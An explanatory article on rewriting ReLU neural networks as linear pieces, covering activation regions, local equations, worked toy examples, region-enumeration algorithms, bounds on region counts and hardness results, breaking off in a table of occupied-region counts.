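# Rewriting ReLU networks as linear pieces, and merging the pieces to make them interpretable

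## What does it mean that a ReLU network consists of linear pieces?

A ReLU (rectified linear unit) network is an artificial neural network whose hidden units all apply the function max(0, z), which passes positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. The space of possible inputs divides into regions, and within each region a single linear equation gives the network's output exactly, so a graph of the output is a surface made of flat facets. To understand a trained network, researchers can write out these regions and their equations, which is called unwrapping the network. The list is often very long, so they also look for ways to merge its entries. Most merging experiments have used small networks and tabular data (rows of numbers, such as loan applications or house records).

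### One input: every neuron adds a kink

In a feedforward network, numbers pass from input to output through layers of hidden units, or neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, then adds up the products and a constant, called the bias, to get z. It outputs max(0, z), the ReLU function, and is "on" when z is positive and "off" otherwise. The output layer computes one more weighted sum, without ReLU. In a yes/no problem, a fixed S-shaped curve then turns this sum into a probability, but the linear equations describe the sum before the curve. Training sets the weights and biases, and unwrapping starts after training, when they are constant.

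A ReLU network with a single input x and one hidden layer can be drawn as a graph of its output against x. A neuron with input weight w and bias b switches on or off at x = −b/w. It contributes nothing on its off side and a line of slope wv on its on side, where v is its output weight, so the graph has a kink at the switching point. Sahs, Pyle and colleagues (2020), in *Shallow Univariate ReLu Networks as Splines*, describe such a network by each kink's location, the change in slope there, and which side is the on side.

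Suppose three neurons compute max(0, x), max(0, x − 1) and max(0, x − 2), and their outputs are added with weights 1, −2 and 1. The sum is zero when x is below 0. At 0 the first neuron turns on and the sum rises with slope 1. At 1 the second turns on and changes the slope from 1 to −1, and at 2 the third turns on and returns the slope to 0. The graph is a tent of height 1 with its peak at x = 1.

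The same holds for any choice of numbers. Each term is a straight line between neighbouring kinks, so the sum of the terms is too, and the sum has no jumps because no term does. Conversely, *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) builds any zigzag by starting with the line through its first segment and adding one ReLU at each corner, with the change of slope there as its coefficient. Arora, Basu and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding Deep Neural Networks with Rectified Linear Units*, prove that a single hidden layer of p neurons is enough for any zigzag with p pieces, and that at least p − 1 are necessary.

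A second hidden layer applies ReLU to functions that already have kinks. Suppose its only neuron receives the tent minus ½. This input is positive only between 0.5 and 1.5, so ReLU leaves a smaller tent on that interval and zero elsewhere. The neuron makes two new kinks, where the old tent crosses height ½, and removes the ones at 0 and 2. A first-layer neuron could make only one kink. *Spline Representation and Redundancies of One-Dimensional ReLU Neural Network Models* (2022) shows that, in general, ReLU turns a function with n kinks into one with at most 2n + 1, because the n kinks separate n + 1 straight stretches, and each stretch can add at most one kink by crossing zero.

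The outcome is again continuous and made of straight stretches, so a third layer can repeat the operation, and a fourth. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) makes this argument for any number of inputs: one neuron is a continuous piecewise linear function with two regions, and a network only adds and composes such functions. The converse holds as well. Arora and colleagues show that some ReLU network computes any given continuous piecewise linear function exactly. (Strictly these functions are piecewise affine, because the equations contain a constant, but most authors write "linear" anyway.)

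### Patterns, regions, equations and pieces

The network that draws the small tent has four neurons, three in the first hidden layer and one in the second. For a given input, the list of their on/off states is the activation pattern. The inputs that share one activation pattern form an activation region. Within a region an off neuron outputs zero and an on neuron outputs its z unchanged, so the network collapses to a single linear formula, the local equation of that region. Moving along the x axis from left to right gives this list (1 means on, and the semicolon separates the two layers):

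| Range of x | Activation pattern | Local equation |
|---|---|---|
| below 0 | 0, 0, 0; 0 | 0 |
| 0 to 0.5 | 1, 0, 0; 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 1, 0, 0; 1 | x − 0.5 |
| 1 to 1.5 | 1, 1, 0; 1 | 1.5 − x |
| 1.5 to 2 | 1, 1, 0; 0 | 0 |
| above 2 | 1, 1, 1; 0 | 0 |

There are six activation regions here but only four straight stretches in the graph, because the regions in the first two rows touch and have the same equation, as do those in the last two. A linear piece is a largest connected set of inputs on which the network follows one equation, so it can contain several activation regions. The flat parts to the left and right of the tent count as two pieces because they do not touch, even though the network outputs 0 on both.

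Even researchers confuse these terms. In *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, Hanin and Rolnick (2019) criticize much of the literature for ignoring the difference between activation regions and linear pieces. In *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025) found six non-equivalent definitions of "linear region" in use and traced small errors in earlier papers to the confusion. A published count of "linear regions" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which definition it uses.

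### Two inputs: the kinks become lines, and the lines bend

With two inputs, the graph is a surface over a plane. For a first-layer neuron, z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is zero along a straight line. This line separates the inputs where the neuron is on from those where it is off, and the surface has a crease along it.

In *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks*, Sudjianto, Knauth and colleagues (2020) analyze a network with two inputs and hidden layers of two and four neurons. The two first-layer lines cross at right angles and divide a square of inputs into four parts. Where both first-layer neurons are off, the second layer receives only constants, so the output is constant. Where both are on, the four second-layer lines run in different directions and form 11 regions. In each of the other two parts, only one first-layer neuron is on, so the four lines are parallel and form five stripes.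 This gives 22 activation regions in total, so most of the 64 on/off patterns that six neurons could have never occur. In the striped parts, for example, the second-layer neurons can turn on only in a fixed order across the stripes, so no input produces a pattern that breaks that order.

The boundary of a second-layer neuron is a bent line in the square. *On the Principles of Deep Feedforward ReLU Networks* (Huang, 2026) derives the bend from what happens at a crossing. When the input crosses the line of an earlier neuron, that neuron turns on and adds a multiple of its z to the later neuron's input, which changes the direction of the later neuron's boundary. The added z is zero on the line itself, so the boundary continues without a gap. *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (Rolnick and Körding, 2019) proves that a neuron's boundary bends exactly where it meets the boundary of a neuron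 in an earlier layer. This holds for all but a negligible set of networks, provided that every activation region is its own linear piece. With more than two inputs, the lines become planes or their higher-dimensional counterparts, and they bend by the same rule.

Every activation region is convex, meaning a straight segment between any two of its points stays inside it, even though neurons' boundaries can bend. The bends lie on the boundaries of earlier neurons, which already separate one region from the next, so inside a region each on/off condition is a linear inequality. Hanin and Rolnick prove that activation regions are convex and point out that linear pieces need not be.

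An example from Stargalla and colleagues is a network with two inputs, x and y, and six neurons in two hidden layers. It computes max(−y, min(0, −x)). Seven activation patterns occur, but two of them occur only on lines, which leaves five regions with area. These form only three linear pieces, with the equations 0, −x and −y, because three of the regions share the equation −y. Those three regions cover the lower half of the plane and the wedge above it between the positive x axis and the diagonal y = x. Merging them leaves one equation instead of three, but the merged region is not convex, so no single list of linear inequalities can describe it.

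Hanin and Rolnick name two ways neighbouring regions can share an equation. A whole layer can be off, as the second layer is on both sides of the small tent, so the states of the other neurons make no difference to the output. Alternatively, the weights can happen to cancel. They also show that, for typical weights, most activation regions lie in different linear pieces.

### Accuracy and fidelity

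A model that replaces several local equations with one can be judged by its accuracy and its fidelity. Accuracy is how well it predicts the true labels, and fidelity is how closely it reproduces the original network's outputs. A model that exactly copies an inaccurate network has perfect fidelity but poor accuracy. A model can also lose fidelity without losing accuracy. For example, a simplified credit model might disagree with the network about one applicant in ten but predict defaults just as well, if the two models are wrong about equally many of those applicants.

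For numerical targets such as house prices, the usual measure of accuracy is the mean squared error, which is the average of the squared differences between predictions and true values. An error of zero means every prediction is exact, and squaring gives large misses extra weight. The error also depends on the units of the target, so comparisons are meaningful within one dataset but rarely across two. Replacing the true values with the network's outputs turns the same formula into a measure of fidelity to the network.

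For yes/no targets, many studies report the AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Because the AUC depends only on the order of the scores, a simplified model can change every score and keep the same AUC. An unchanged AUC is therefore weak evidence that the simplified model matches the original.

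### Why rewrite a network, and why the list needs merging

A linear equation is one of the easiest models in statistics to interpret, because each coefficient gives the change in output when one feature rises by one unit and the others stay fixed. For a local equation, this holds as long as the input stays inside its region. A network's raw weights can't be read this way. Sahs and colleagues note that doubling a neuron's input weight and bias and halving its output weight leaves the function unchanged, so infinitely many sets of weights represent the same function. Such rescaling does not change the local equations.

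The rewriting is also exact. For every input in its region, a local equation returns the network's own output. Explanation methods that work on any kind of model, such as LIME and SHAP, rely on estimates instead. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of one input, records the model's outputs for them, and fits a simple model, usually a linear one, to the results. SHAP divides a single prediction among the input features, crediting each with its average effect on the output as features are added in different orders. Sudjianto and colleagues object that such methods often rest on crude assumptions, and they cite an attack that may hide a model's bias from both LIME and SHAP.

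An exact list of a network's linear pieces can be very long. Sudjianto and colleagues trained a network with four hidden layers of 40 neurons on a credit dataset from the scoring company FICO, with 9,871 examples and 35 features. They wrote down only the regions that contained training data and still obtained 7,423 local equations, nearly one for each of the roughly 7,900 training examples (80% of the dataset). Each equation has 35 coefficients and a constant, so the list contains about 267,000 numbers, some forty times as many as the network's roughly 6,400 weights and biases. Each equation is easy to read on its own, but the length of the full list leads researchers to merge equations.

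## How is a trained network rewritten as regions and equations?

Running one input through the network shows which neurons are on, which is enough to find one local equation and the inequalities that bound its region. Finding the other regions is harder. Some methods list only the regions that contain data, which takes little compute but misses the rest. Others search for every region in a chosen part of the input space, which has so far been practical only for networks with a handful of input variables.

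### Deriving the local equation

Consider a network with two hidden layers, and write the weights of each layer as a matrix with one row per neuron. If x stands for the list of input features, the first hidden layer computes W₁x + b₁, where W₁ is its weight matrix and b₁ the list of its biases, and then applies ReLU to every entry. The second layer does the same to the result, using W₂ and b₂. The output layer multiplies by W₃ and adds b₃, without ReLU. As a single formula:

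output = W₃ · ReLU(W₂ · ReLU(W₁x + b₁) + b₂) + b₃

ReLU is the only part of this formula that isn't linear. For a known activation pattern, however, it just multiplies the z of each "on" neuron by 1 and the z of each "off" neuron by 0. Sudjianto and colleagues write this step as multiplication by a diagonal matrix. The matrix D₁ has the on/off states of the first layer along its diagonal and zeros everywhere else, and D₂ does the same job for the second layer. Replacing each ReLU with its matrix gives:

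output = W₃D₂(W₂D₁(W₁x + b₁) + b₂) + b₃

Multiplying out the brackets separates the part that depends on x from the part that doesn't:

output = (W₃D₂W₂D₁W₁)x + (W₃D₂W₂D₁b₁ + W₃D₂b₂ + b₃)

The first bracket is a single row of numbers, one weight for each input feature. The second bracket is a single number, the constant. Each layer's biases contribute to it after passing through the later layers. The weights and the constant together define the local equation. Extra hidden layers make the products longer but don't change the argument. In a problem with several classes, W₃ has one row per class, so each region has one equation per class.

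Knauth (2020), in *The Self-Simplifying Machine*, reaches the same equation by setting some weights to zero. An off neuron outputs zero, so zeroing the column of the next weight matrix that multiplies its output doesn't change the result. Knauth calls a region trivial if a whole layer is off there, which makes the output constant, so no decision boundary can pass through the region.

### Deriving the region's inequalities

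The inequalities come from the same calculation, stopped at each hidden layer to get z. In the first hidden layer, z is W₁x + b₁, and in the second it is W₂D₁W₁x + W₂D₁b₁ + b₂, which is again linear in x. Each neuron therefore contributes one linear inequality, which requires its z to be positive if the neuron is on in this pattern and zero or negative if it is off. An input has the pattern exactly when it satisfies all these inequalities, so a network with N neurons has N inequalities per region, some of which may be redundant. Papers differ on whether a neuron with z = 0 counts as on or off, but the choice doesn't affect the output because ReLU returns zero there.

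The formula for the second layer contains D₁, so a second-layer neuron's boundary bends where a first-layer neuron switches. Knauth proves that in a network with a single hidden layer, the N neurons have at most N boundaries, which stay the same across the whole input space. A region is determined by which side of each boundary it lies on.

### A worked example

Knauth illustrates activation patterns with a toy network that has two inputs, three neurons in its first hidden layer and two in its second:

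- The first-layer neurons have weights (3, 2), (−1, 1) and (1, 0), with biases 2, −1 and −1.
- The second-layer neurons have weights (2, 1, −5) and (0, 7, −4), with biases −2 and 1.
- The output has weights (1, −4) and bias −5.

For the input (2, 1), the first-layer values of z are 10, −2 and 1. The second neuron is off, so the layer passes on 10, 0 and 1. In the second layer, z is 2·10 + 1·0 − 5·1 − 2 = 13 for the first neuron and 0·10 + 7·0 − 4·1 + 1 = −3 for the second, which is therefore off. The output is 1·13 − 4·0 − 5 = 8. The S-shaped curve turns this into a probability of about 0.9997, so the network assigns the input to class 1. The activation pattern for neurons 1 to 5 is 1, 0, 1; 1, 0.

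Repeating the calculation with x₁ and x₂ in place of the numbers gives the local equation. Neurons 2 and 5 are off and drop out. Neuron 4 then has

z = 2(3x₁ + 2x₂ + 2) − 5(x₁ − 1) − 2 = x₁ + 4x₂ + 7,

and subtracting 5 gives the output, x₁ + 4x₂ + 2. At (2, 1) this is 2 + 4 + 2 = 8, as before. Five neurons with 12 weights between inputs and hidden layers alone have become two coefficients and a constant.

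The five inequalities are:

| Neuron | State | z in this region | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | on | 3x₁ + 2x₂ + 2 | 3x₁ + 2x₂ > −2 |
| 2 | off | −x₁ + x₂ − 1 | x₂ ≤ x₁ + 1 |
| 3 | on | x₁ − 1 | x₁ > 1 |
| 4 | on | x₁ + 4x₂ + 7 | x₁ + 4x₂ > −7 |
| 5 | off | −4x₁ + 5 | x₁ ≥ 1.25 |

Two of the conditions are redundant. Any input with x₁ ≥ 1.25 also has x₁ > 1, and the conditions for neurons 4 and 5 together imply the one for neuron 1. So the region has only three sides. It starts at the vertical line x₁ = 1.25 and widens to the right without end, between a rising line above and a gently falling line below.

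The coefficients apply only within these limits. Starting from (2, 1) with x₂ fixed, each unit of x₁ adds exactly 1 to the output as long as x₁ stays at or above 1.25. With x₁ fixed, each unit of x₂ adds exactly 4 while x₂ lies between −2.25 and 3. The predicted class changes along the line x₁ + 4x₂ + 2 = 0, where the output is zero. This line runs through the region, so the region contains inputs of both predicted classes. The line for another region can lie entirely outside that region, as Knauth notes, and then every input in the region has the same predicted class.

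The example also shows a boundary bending. The side x₁ = 1.25 is part of neuron 5's boundary, which is vertical only while neuron 2 is off. Above the line x₂ = x₁ + 1, neuron 2 is on and adds 7 times its own z to neuron 5's z, so the boundary becomes 7x₂ = 11x₁ + 2. The two parts meet at (1.25, 2.25), on the line where neuron 2 switches.

### Listing the regions that data reach

Each input in a dataset identifies a region. *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (Chu, Hu and colleagues, 2018) uses this in a method called OpenBox, which computes the activation pattern of each training example in turn. If the pattern is new, OpenBox stores the region's inequalities and its local equation. Otherwise, it moves on to the next example. The final list contains the regions that hold at least one training example.

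The amount of computation grows with the number of examples, regardless of how many patterns are possible, so the method can be used with many inputs. The networks in the OpenBox experiments had 22 hidden neurons for data with two features and 10 for images of 784 pixels.

Sudjianto and colleagues use the same procedure in their unwrapper, part of a Python package called Aletheia. They applied it to networks with up to 160 hidden neurons and 35 features. For each occupied region, the package reports the number of training examples, the mean and spread of their labels, and how well the local equation predicts labels both inside the region and across the whole training set. They suggest that sampling could speed up the search for datasets with millions of examples.

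A list made this way omits every region without a training example. Sudjianto and colleagues plot the occupied regions for one of their datasets, 2,000 noisy points on two concentric circles, and large connected areas of the plane are blank. These omissions matter because new inputs often fall into regions that aren't on the list.

Joyce and Verschelde (2025), in *Computing Linear Regions in Neural Networks with Skip Connections*, measured how often new inputs do. They wanted to speed up predictions by storing local equations and reusing them, which works only if new inputs land in regions that the training data have already reached. They trained networks on handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset), greyscale photographs of objects (CIFAR-10) and house numbers (SVHN), stored the pattern of every training image, and counted the test images whose pattern was among them. The percentages below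 are averages over 50 ordinary networks of each size:

| Hidden layers | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 layers of 8 neurons | 99.7% | 91.3% | 96.0% |
| 3 layers of 16 neurons | 93.5% | 24.4% | 48.1% |
| 3 layers of 32 neurons | 32.0% | 0.07% | 0.7% |

The largest of these networks has only 96 hidden neurons, but on CIFAR-10 its list, built from 50,000 training images, covers about seven of the 10,000 test images. The larger networks were also more accurate. On SVHN, average accuracy rose from 49% to 72% between the first row and the last, while coverage fell from 96% to under 1%. Tabular data with fewer features could behave differently from these image data. But the credit network of Sudjianto and colleagues had almost as many occupied regions as training examples, which suggests that many new applicants would also fall outside its list.

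If a new input falls in a region missing from the list, running it through the network still gives the pattern and equation needed to explain its prediction. The region can then be added to the list. Missing regions matter for claims about the whole network. For example, a bank can check whether a higher income ever lowers an applicant's score by looking at the sign of the income coefficient in every listed equation, but the answer won't cover regions that contain no training examples.

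### Enumerating every region

One way to find all the regions is to check, for every possible activation pattern, whether its inequalities have a common solution. Each check is a routine linear program, a calculation that finds the largest or smallest value of a linear expression under linear constraints, or establishes that no input meets them. The obstacle is the number of patterns, which is 2⁵ = 32 for Knauth's toy network but 2¹⁶⁰, or about 10⁴⁸, for a network with 160 neurons.

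Most of these patterns are impossible, and a search can discard many of them at once. In the toy network, neuron 5 gives neuron 1 a weight of zero. If neurons 2 and 3 are both off, neuron 5's z equals its bias of 1, so neuron 5 must be on. This rules out every pattern with neurons 2, 3 and 5 all off, whatever the states of neurons 1 and 4.

#### The search for networks with skip connections

Joyce and Verschelde arrange the patterns as a tree, with the first layer's states at the top and later layers' states below. One algorithm computes a pattern's inequalities layer by layer, and another searches the tree for the patterns that occur. They write the calculation in tropical arithmetic, where addition means taking the larger of two numbers. The resulting inequalities are the same as those derived above.

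The algorithms also handle skip connections, which add the output of an earlier layer to the input of a later one. This changes only the bookkeeping, because within a region the outputs of both layers are linear in x, so their sum is too.

Joyce and Verschelde enumerated and plotted the regions of networks with two inputs and either two or five hidden layers of five neurons each. They trained the networks on four mathematical functions so they could compare the regions with each function's shape. With five layers, the regions followed the contours of the three smoother functions. For the fourth, which they chose because it was too difficult for such small networks, tiny regions clustered near the centre and very uneven ones lay towards the edges. They interpret this as a sign of overfitting, meaning that a model fits peculiarities of its training data that don't carry over to new data.

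#### SkelEx: building the surface from its corners

Pukowski and Lu (2023), in *SkelEx and BoundEx*, avoid activation patterns and work directly with the geometry. Their algorithm, SkelEx, starts with a box that contains all the inputs of interest, such as ages from 0 to 125. Over this box, each first-layer neuron's z is a flat, tilted surface, which SkelEx stores as a polygon with the surface's height at every corner. It then repeats two steps for each layer:

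1. Apply ReLU to each polygon. Where the height changes sign along an edge, SkelEx adds a new corner at the crossing point. It then cuts the polygon there and raises all negative heights to zero.
2. Combine the neurons. SkelEx lays the polygon maps of all neurons in the layer on top of each other, so that every overlap becomes a polygon of its own. At each corner it adds up the heights, multiplied by the next neuron's weights, and finally adds the bias.

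In the one-input tent example, the second-layer neuron cut off everything below height ½ through these steps. After each ReLU, SkelEx also joins neighbouring polygons that have the same slope, so it keeps fewer regions than a search by activation pattern would.

Storing corners is practical with two inputs but impractical with many, because a box with n inputs has 2ⁿ corners. For the 35 features of the credit data, the starting box alone would have about 34 billion, and SkelEx needs such a description for every first-layer neuron. Pukowski and Lu used two inputs in all their experiments, partly because the geometry library in their implementation can't handle polygons in higher dimensions. For one dataset, about weights on a balance scale, they reduced four features to two by multiplying each weight by its distance from the pivot.

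#### AffineLens: moving from neighbour to neighbour

Wei, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *AffineLens*, describe regions by their inequalities, as in the derivation above, and so don't need to store corners. Their algorithm also starts with a bounded box and processes the network one layer at a time:

1. For each neuron in the layer, use linear programs to test whether its boundary crosses the current region. If it doesn't, the neuron has the same state throughout and can't divide the region.
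2. Choose a point in the region and find the smaller region around it, as bounded by the remaining neurons.
3. Remove redundant inequalities, then cross each side of the smaller region to find its neighbours, and continue from every neighbour not yet visited.
4. When no new neighbours appear, repeat the search inside each smaller region with the neurons of the next layer.

Wei and colleagues prove that the search misses no region with volume inside the box. They draw a straight line between any two of the smaller regions. The larger region that contains them is convex, so the line stays inside it. Shifting one endpoint slightly, if necessary, ensures that the line crosses the neurons' boundaries one at a time. Each crossing leads from a region to its neighbour, so a search that crosses every side reaches all the smaller regions.

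Finding every region can take a lot of computation. In the worst case, the number of linear programs grows roughly as the width of the layers raised to the power of the number of inputs times the number of layers. For a single hidden layer of 64 neurons, AffineLens found 742 regions with two inputs and 2,149,855 with five, the largest number of inputs for which Wei and colleagues reported a full count. They mapped the regions of convolutional networks, a type commonly used for images, only in two-dimensional projections along two randomly chosen input dimensions. They acknowledge that the computation required may rule out very wide or deep networks and boxes with many dimensions.

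#### Other searches and partial shortcuts

Stargalla and colleagues review several other algorithms. Some also spread from one region to its neighbours, and one recursively divides the space along the neurons' boundaries. Others use mixed-integer programming, which is linear programming with some variables restricted to whole numbers, so a 0 or 1 can represent each neuron's state.

The survey *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023) describes two ways to reduce the work. Restricting the search to a subspace, such as a plane through the input space, limits the number of regions to find. Sampling points and recording their activation patterns takes even less computation, but gives only a lower bound on the number of regions. Using the inputs in a dataset also gives only a lower bound. Random sampling is also a poor way to find regions missing from a list. Wei and colleagues cite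 earlier work showing that uniform sampling becomes exponentially less efficient at finding small regions as the number of input dimensions grows.

Listing only the regions that contain data is therefore the practical choice for a tabular dataset with dozens of features. Listing every region is most useful for studying how networks divide a space of two or three inputs, where it can also reveal regions without data.

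### What "exact" guarantees

A local equation reproduces the network's output for every input in its region, including inputs that weren't in the training data. Chu and colleagues call the whole set of equations exact if it is mathematically equivalent to the network. A list of occupied regions is equivalent to the network only for inputs in those regions.

A region's equation can't be relied on for inputs on the other side of a border. In Knauth's toy network, moving from (2, 1) to (1.1, −0.5) crosses the line x₁ = 1.25 and turns neuron 5 on. The equation on the far side is 17x₁ + 4x₂ − 18, which equals −1.3 at the new point, so the network predicts class 0. The old equation would give 1.1, which would mean class 1. The two equations agree on the border, but the coefficient of x₁ changes there from 1 to 17.

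Chu and colleagues also want explanations to be consistent, meaning that similar inputs get similar explanations. Their method achieves this within a region, where all inputs share one equation. But two almost identical inputs on opposite sides of a border can get equations with very different coefficients, even though both explanations are exact.

In a trained network, a region's equation can fail badly outside that region. For the two-circles data, Sudjianto and colleagues report that the equation of the second-largest region, which contains 60 training points, has an AUC of 0.92 on those points but only 0.50 on the whole training set, no better than guessing. A low overall AUC is expected, because no straight line can separate a circle from a larger one around it. On a dataset of Boston house prices, the equation of the largest region has a mean squared error of 0.0025 on the region's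 own 20 houses and 0.036 on the whole training set, about 14 times as much.

The credit network is a partial exception. At least three of the equations for its ten largest regions rank applicants well across the training set, as well as inside their own regions, where they reproduce the network exactly.

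## How many pieces are there, and how many contain data?

A network's size sets an upper limit on its number of activation regions. Trained networks stay far below this limit, but those with dozens of inputs can still have far more regions than anyone could list. Only some regions contain examples from a given dataset, and many of those contain just one.

### Upper bounds

A network with N hidden neurons has at most 2ᴺ activation regions, because each neuron is either on or off. With two inputs and two hidden layers of four neurons, that makes 2⁸ = 256. Geometry rules out many of these patterns, and Plate, Ganzer and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks*, review several tighter bounds. One of them, which Montúfar published in 2017, goes through the network layer by layer:

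1. The boundaries of the four first-layer neurons are straight lines in the plane. The first line makes two parts, and the next three add at most 2, 3 and 4 more, because a new line adds one part plus one for every earlier line it crosses. The total is at most 11.
2. Within each of these parts, the second-layer boundaries are also straight, because they bend only at first-layer boundaries. Four more lines divide each part into at most 11 again.
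3. The whole network therefore has at most 11 × 11 = 121 regions.

In general, a layer of n neurons multiplies the bound by C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d), where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j neurons from n, and d is the smaller of the number of inputs and the width of the narrowest earlier layer. In the example, n is 4 and d is 2, so the sum is 1 + 4 + 6 = 11.

*On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2014) proves that some choice of weights gives this network at least 44 regions, so the true maximum is between 44 and 121. Eight neurons in a single layer could make at most 1 + 8 + 28 = 37. The maximum grows exponentially as more layers of the same width are added.

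*Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (Serra et al., 2017) tightened the bound further by accounting for bottlenecks. For the two-input network described earlier, with layers of two and four neurons, Montúfar's bound is 4 × 11 = 44, because it allows 11 regions in each of the four parts made by the first layer. The improved bound accounts for first-layer neurons that are off and gives 11 + 5 + 5 + 1 = 22, which is exactly the number of regions the network has.

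With many inputs, the layer-by-layer formula helps much less. For the credit network, with 35 inputs and 160 neurons, it gives about 10⁴⁸, almost the same as 2¹⁶⁰.

### Why trained networks stay far below the bounds

Hanin and Rolnick studied the average number of regions instead of the maximum. They found that a network with N neurons and n inputs typically has about Nⁿ/n! regions when N is much larger than n, however the neurons are arranged in layers. For two inputs and three layers of 32 neurons, this gives 96²/2 = 4,608 regions. Montúfar's bound on the maximum for the same network is about 148 million.

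The one-input case shows why. A region ends where some neuron's z crosses zero, so a neuron can create many regions only if its z crosses zero many times. A deep network can achieve this if its first layer folds the input into a zigzag and each later layer folds the zigzag again, doubling the number of teeth. But every tooth must cross the level at which the next layer's neurons switch, which requires either very steep slopes or biases that match the zigzag closely. Random starting weights rarely provide either, and training doesn't easily produce them. A typical neuron therefore switches only a few times along a line, wherever it is in the network. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) proves that the average number of regions on an interval is proportional to the interval's length times the number of neurons.

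The proof for more inputs assumes that the neurons' slopes stay moderate and that their biases don't cluster around particular values. Training could break these assumptions, so Hanin and Rolnick also counted regions during training. They chose tasks on which extra regions should help, such as memorizing random labels for points in a plane. The count rose as the network memorized more, but never exceeded a small multiple of its starting value. A network with 96 neurons kept roughly 96 regions along lines through the space of MNIST digit images, even with some of the labels randomized.

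These experiments covered only lines and planes. If the same rule holds for 35 inputs, the credit network has about as many regions as a single layer of 160 neurons, which can have more than 10³⁵. That is a tiny fraction of 10⁴⁸, but far more than the number of applicants in any dataset.

### Fewer regions on harder tasks

Training on a harder task can leave a network with fewer regions than it started with. In *Expressivity Saturation*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained networks with three layers of 32 neurons on random points in a square, each with a random yes/no label. They made the task harder by adding points, and counted every region inside the square. All the networks began with about 1,150 regions. After 50,000 passes through the data, networks trained on 500 points averaged 4,229 regions, those trained on 2,000 averaged 1,925, and those trained on 10,000 averaged 41.

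The networks with 10,000 points had also failed to learn a useful boundary between the two classes. Hanin and Rolnick had seen a milder version of this. At the largest amount of memorization they tried, the count stopped rising and the network essentially failed to learn. A low count can mean that training failed, so it isn't evidence on its own that a network has found a simple solution.

The size of the drop depends on how the network is trained. With 5,000 points and 10,000 passes, the usual training method left 452 regions, but plain stochastic gradient descent, a simpler method, left 962. Qi and colleagues count both as a collapse, although the second is only about a sixth below the starting value. The drop was also measured on random labels, which contain no pattern to learn. On a learnable dataset of two interlocking crescents, the regions and the class boundary both became more refined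 as training went on.

In another experiment, Qi and colleagues trained three-layer networks to reproduce one-input functions with a known number of straight pieces. By their formula, a function with 16 pieces needs at least five neurons. The smallest network that reliably learned such a function had 144 neurons, and no network they tried, up to 192 neurons, learned a function with 24 pieces. Training evidently uses only a small part of what these networks could represent.

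### Six definitions of a region

The number of regions also depends on how "region" is defined. The table gives the six definitions that Stargalla and colleagues found in the literature, with the resulting counts for two examples from the first section, the small tent and the two-input function max(−y, min(0, −x)).

| Definition | What counts as one region | Small tent | Two-input function |
|---|---|---|---|
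| Activation region | all inputs with one activation pattern, even if they form only a line or a point | 6 | 7 |
| Proper activation region | the same, but only if it has length, area or volume | 6 | 5 |
| Convex region | one part of the smallest possible division into convex parts, each with a single equation | 4 | 4 |
| Open connected region | a largest connected set with one equation, without its border | 4 | 3 |
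| Closed connected region | the same, with its border | 4 | 3 |
| Affine region | all inputs with one equation, connected or not | 3 | 3 |

When two separate areas share an equation and are joined by a line, the closed definition counts them as one region and the open definition counts them as two. Stargalla and colleagues prove that the count never rises from one row to the next, and they give a function for which the last three counts are 9, 8 and 7.

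The first two definitions depend on how the network is built, while the other four depend only on the function it computes. Two networks that compute the same function can therefore have different numbers of activation regions but must have the same number of affine regions. Unwrapping produces activation regions, so its counts are at the high end of this range.

### What the hardness results rule out

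Stargalla and colleagues also prove that counting regions exactly is #P-hard under all six definitions, even with one hidden layer. This means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions to any puzzle whose solutions are easy to check. If a widely believed conjecture is true, no algorithm can count the regions of every network in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the network's size.

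The proof starts from a known hard problem, counting the parts that a set of flat boundaries divides a space into. Stargalla and colleagues build a network with one neuron per boundary and choose the weights so that every part gets its own equation. Counting the network's regions by any of the six definitions then also counts the parts.

This is a worst-case result. The hard examples have boundaries that meet in special ways, such as all passing through one point. Hanin and Rolnick note that for a single hidden layer with random weights and biases, the number of activation regions always equals the layer's sum in Montúfar's bound, so it is easy to calculate. In deeper networks the number varies with the weights, and no such shortcut is available.

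With two hidden layers, it becomes hard even to tell whether a network computes anything other than a single linear equation. For one hidden layer, an efficient test groups the neurons that share a boundary and checks whether their changes of slope cancel. For two layers, Stargalla and colleagues encode a logic puzzle in a network whose inputs stand for yes/no answers. The output is zero everywhere except for a small bump around each combination of answers that solves the puzzle. The network therefore has more than one linear piece exactly when the puzzle has a solution, and the number of combinations doubles with each extra input.

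No efficient algorithm can check, for every pair of networks with at least two hidden layers, whether they compute the same function. With three or more hidden layers, any efficient algorithm's estimate of the number of linear pieces will be wrong by an exponentially large factor for some networks. Both results rest on standard assumptions in complexity theory. For one hidden layer, it is still unknown whether good estimates are possible.

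Exact counts are still possible when a network is small in some respect. Serra and colleagues counted all the regions of networks with 22 neurons trained on MNIST images. Each image has 784 pixels, but 22 neurons allow only about 4.2 million patterns. Searches like AffineLens can handle more neurons when there are few input dimensions. Finding the region and equation for a given input also remains easy.

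Gaines and Bi (2026) prove in *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks* that, for all but a negligible set of weights, a region has on average at most twice as many neighbours as the network has inputs. Each neighbour lies across one side of the region, so regions in the credit network have at most 70 sides on average, and at least 90 of a region's 160 inequalities are redundant on average. In their experiments, regions that contained data tended to have more neighbours than empty ones.

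### How many regions contain data

Sudjianto and colleagues counted occupied regions in networks trained on four datasets: a one-dimensional wave, the two concentric circles, the Boston house prices and the FICO credit data. Each network had four hidden layers of 40 neurons, except the Boston network, which had two layers of 20. The last column gives the share of occupied regions that contain only one training example or, for the two yes/no problems, only one class:

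| Dataset | Inputs | Training examples | Occupied regions | Single example or class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wave | 1 | 1,600 | 64 | not reported |
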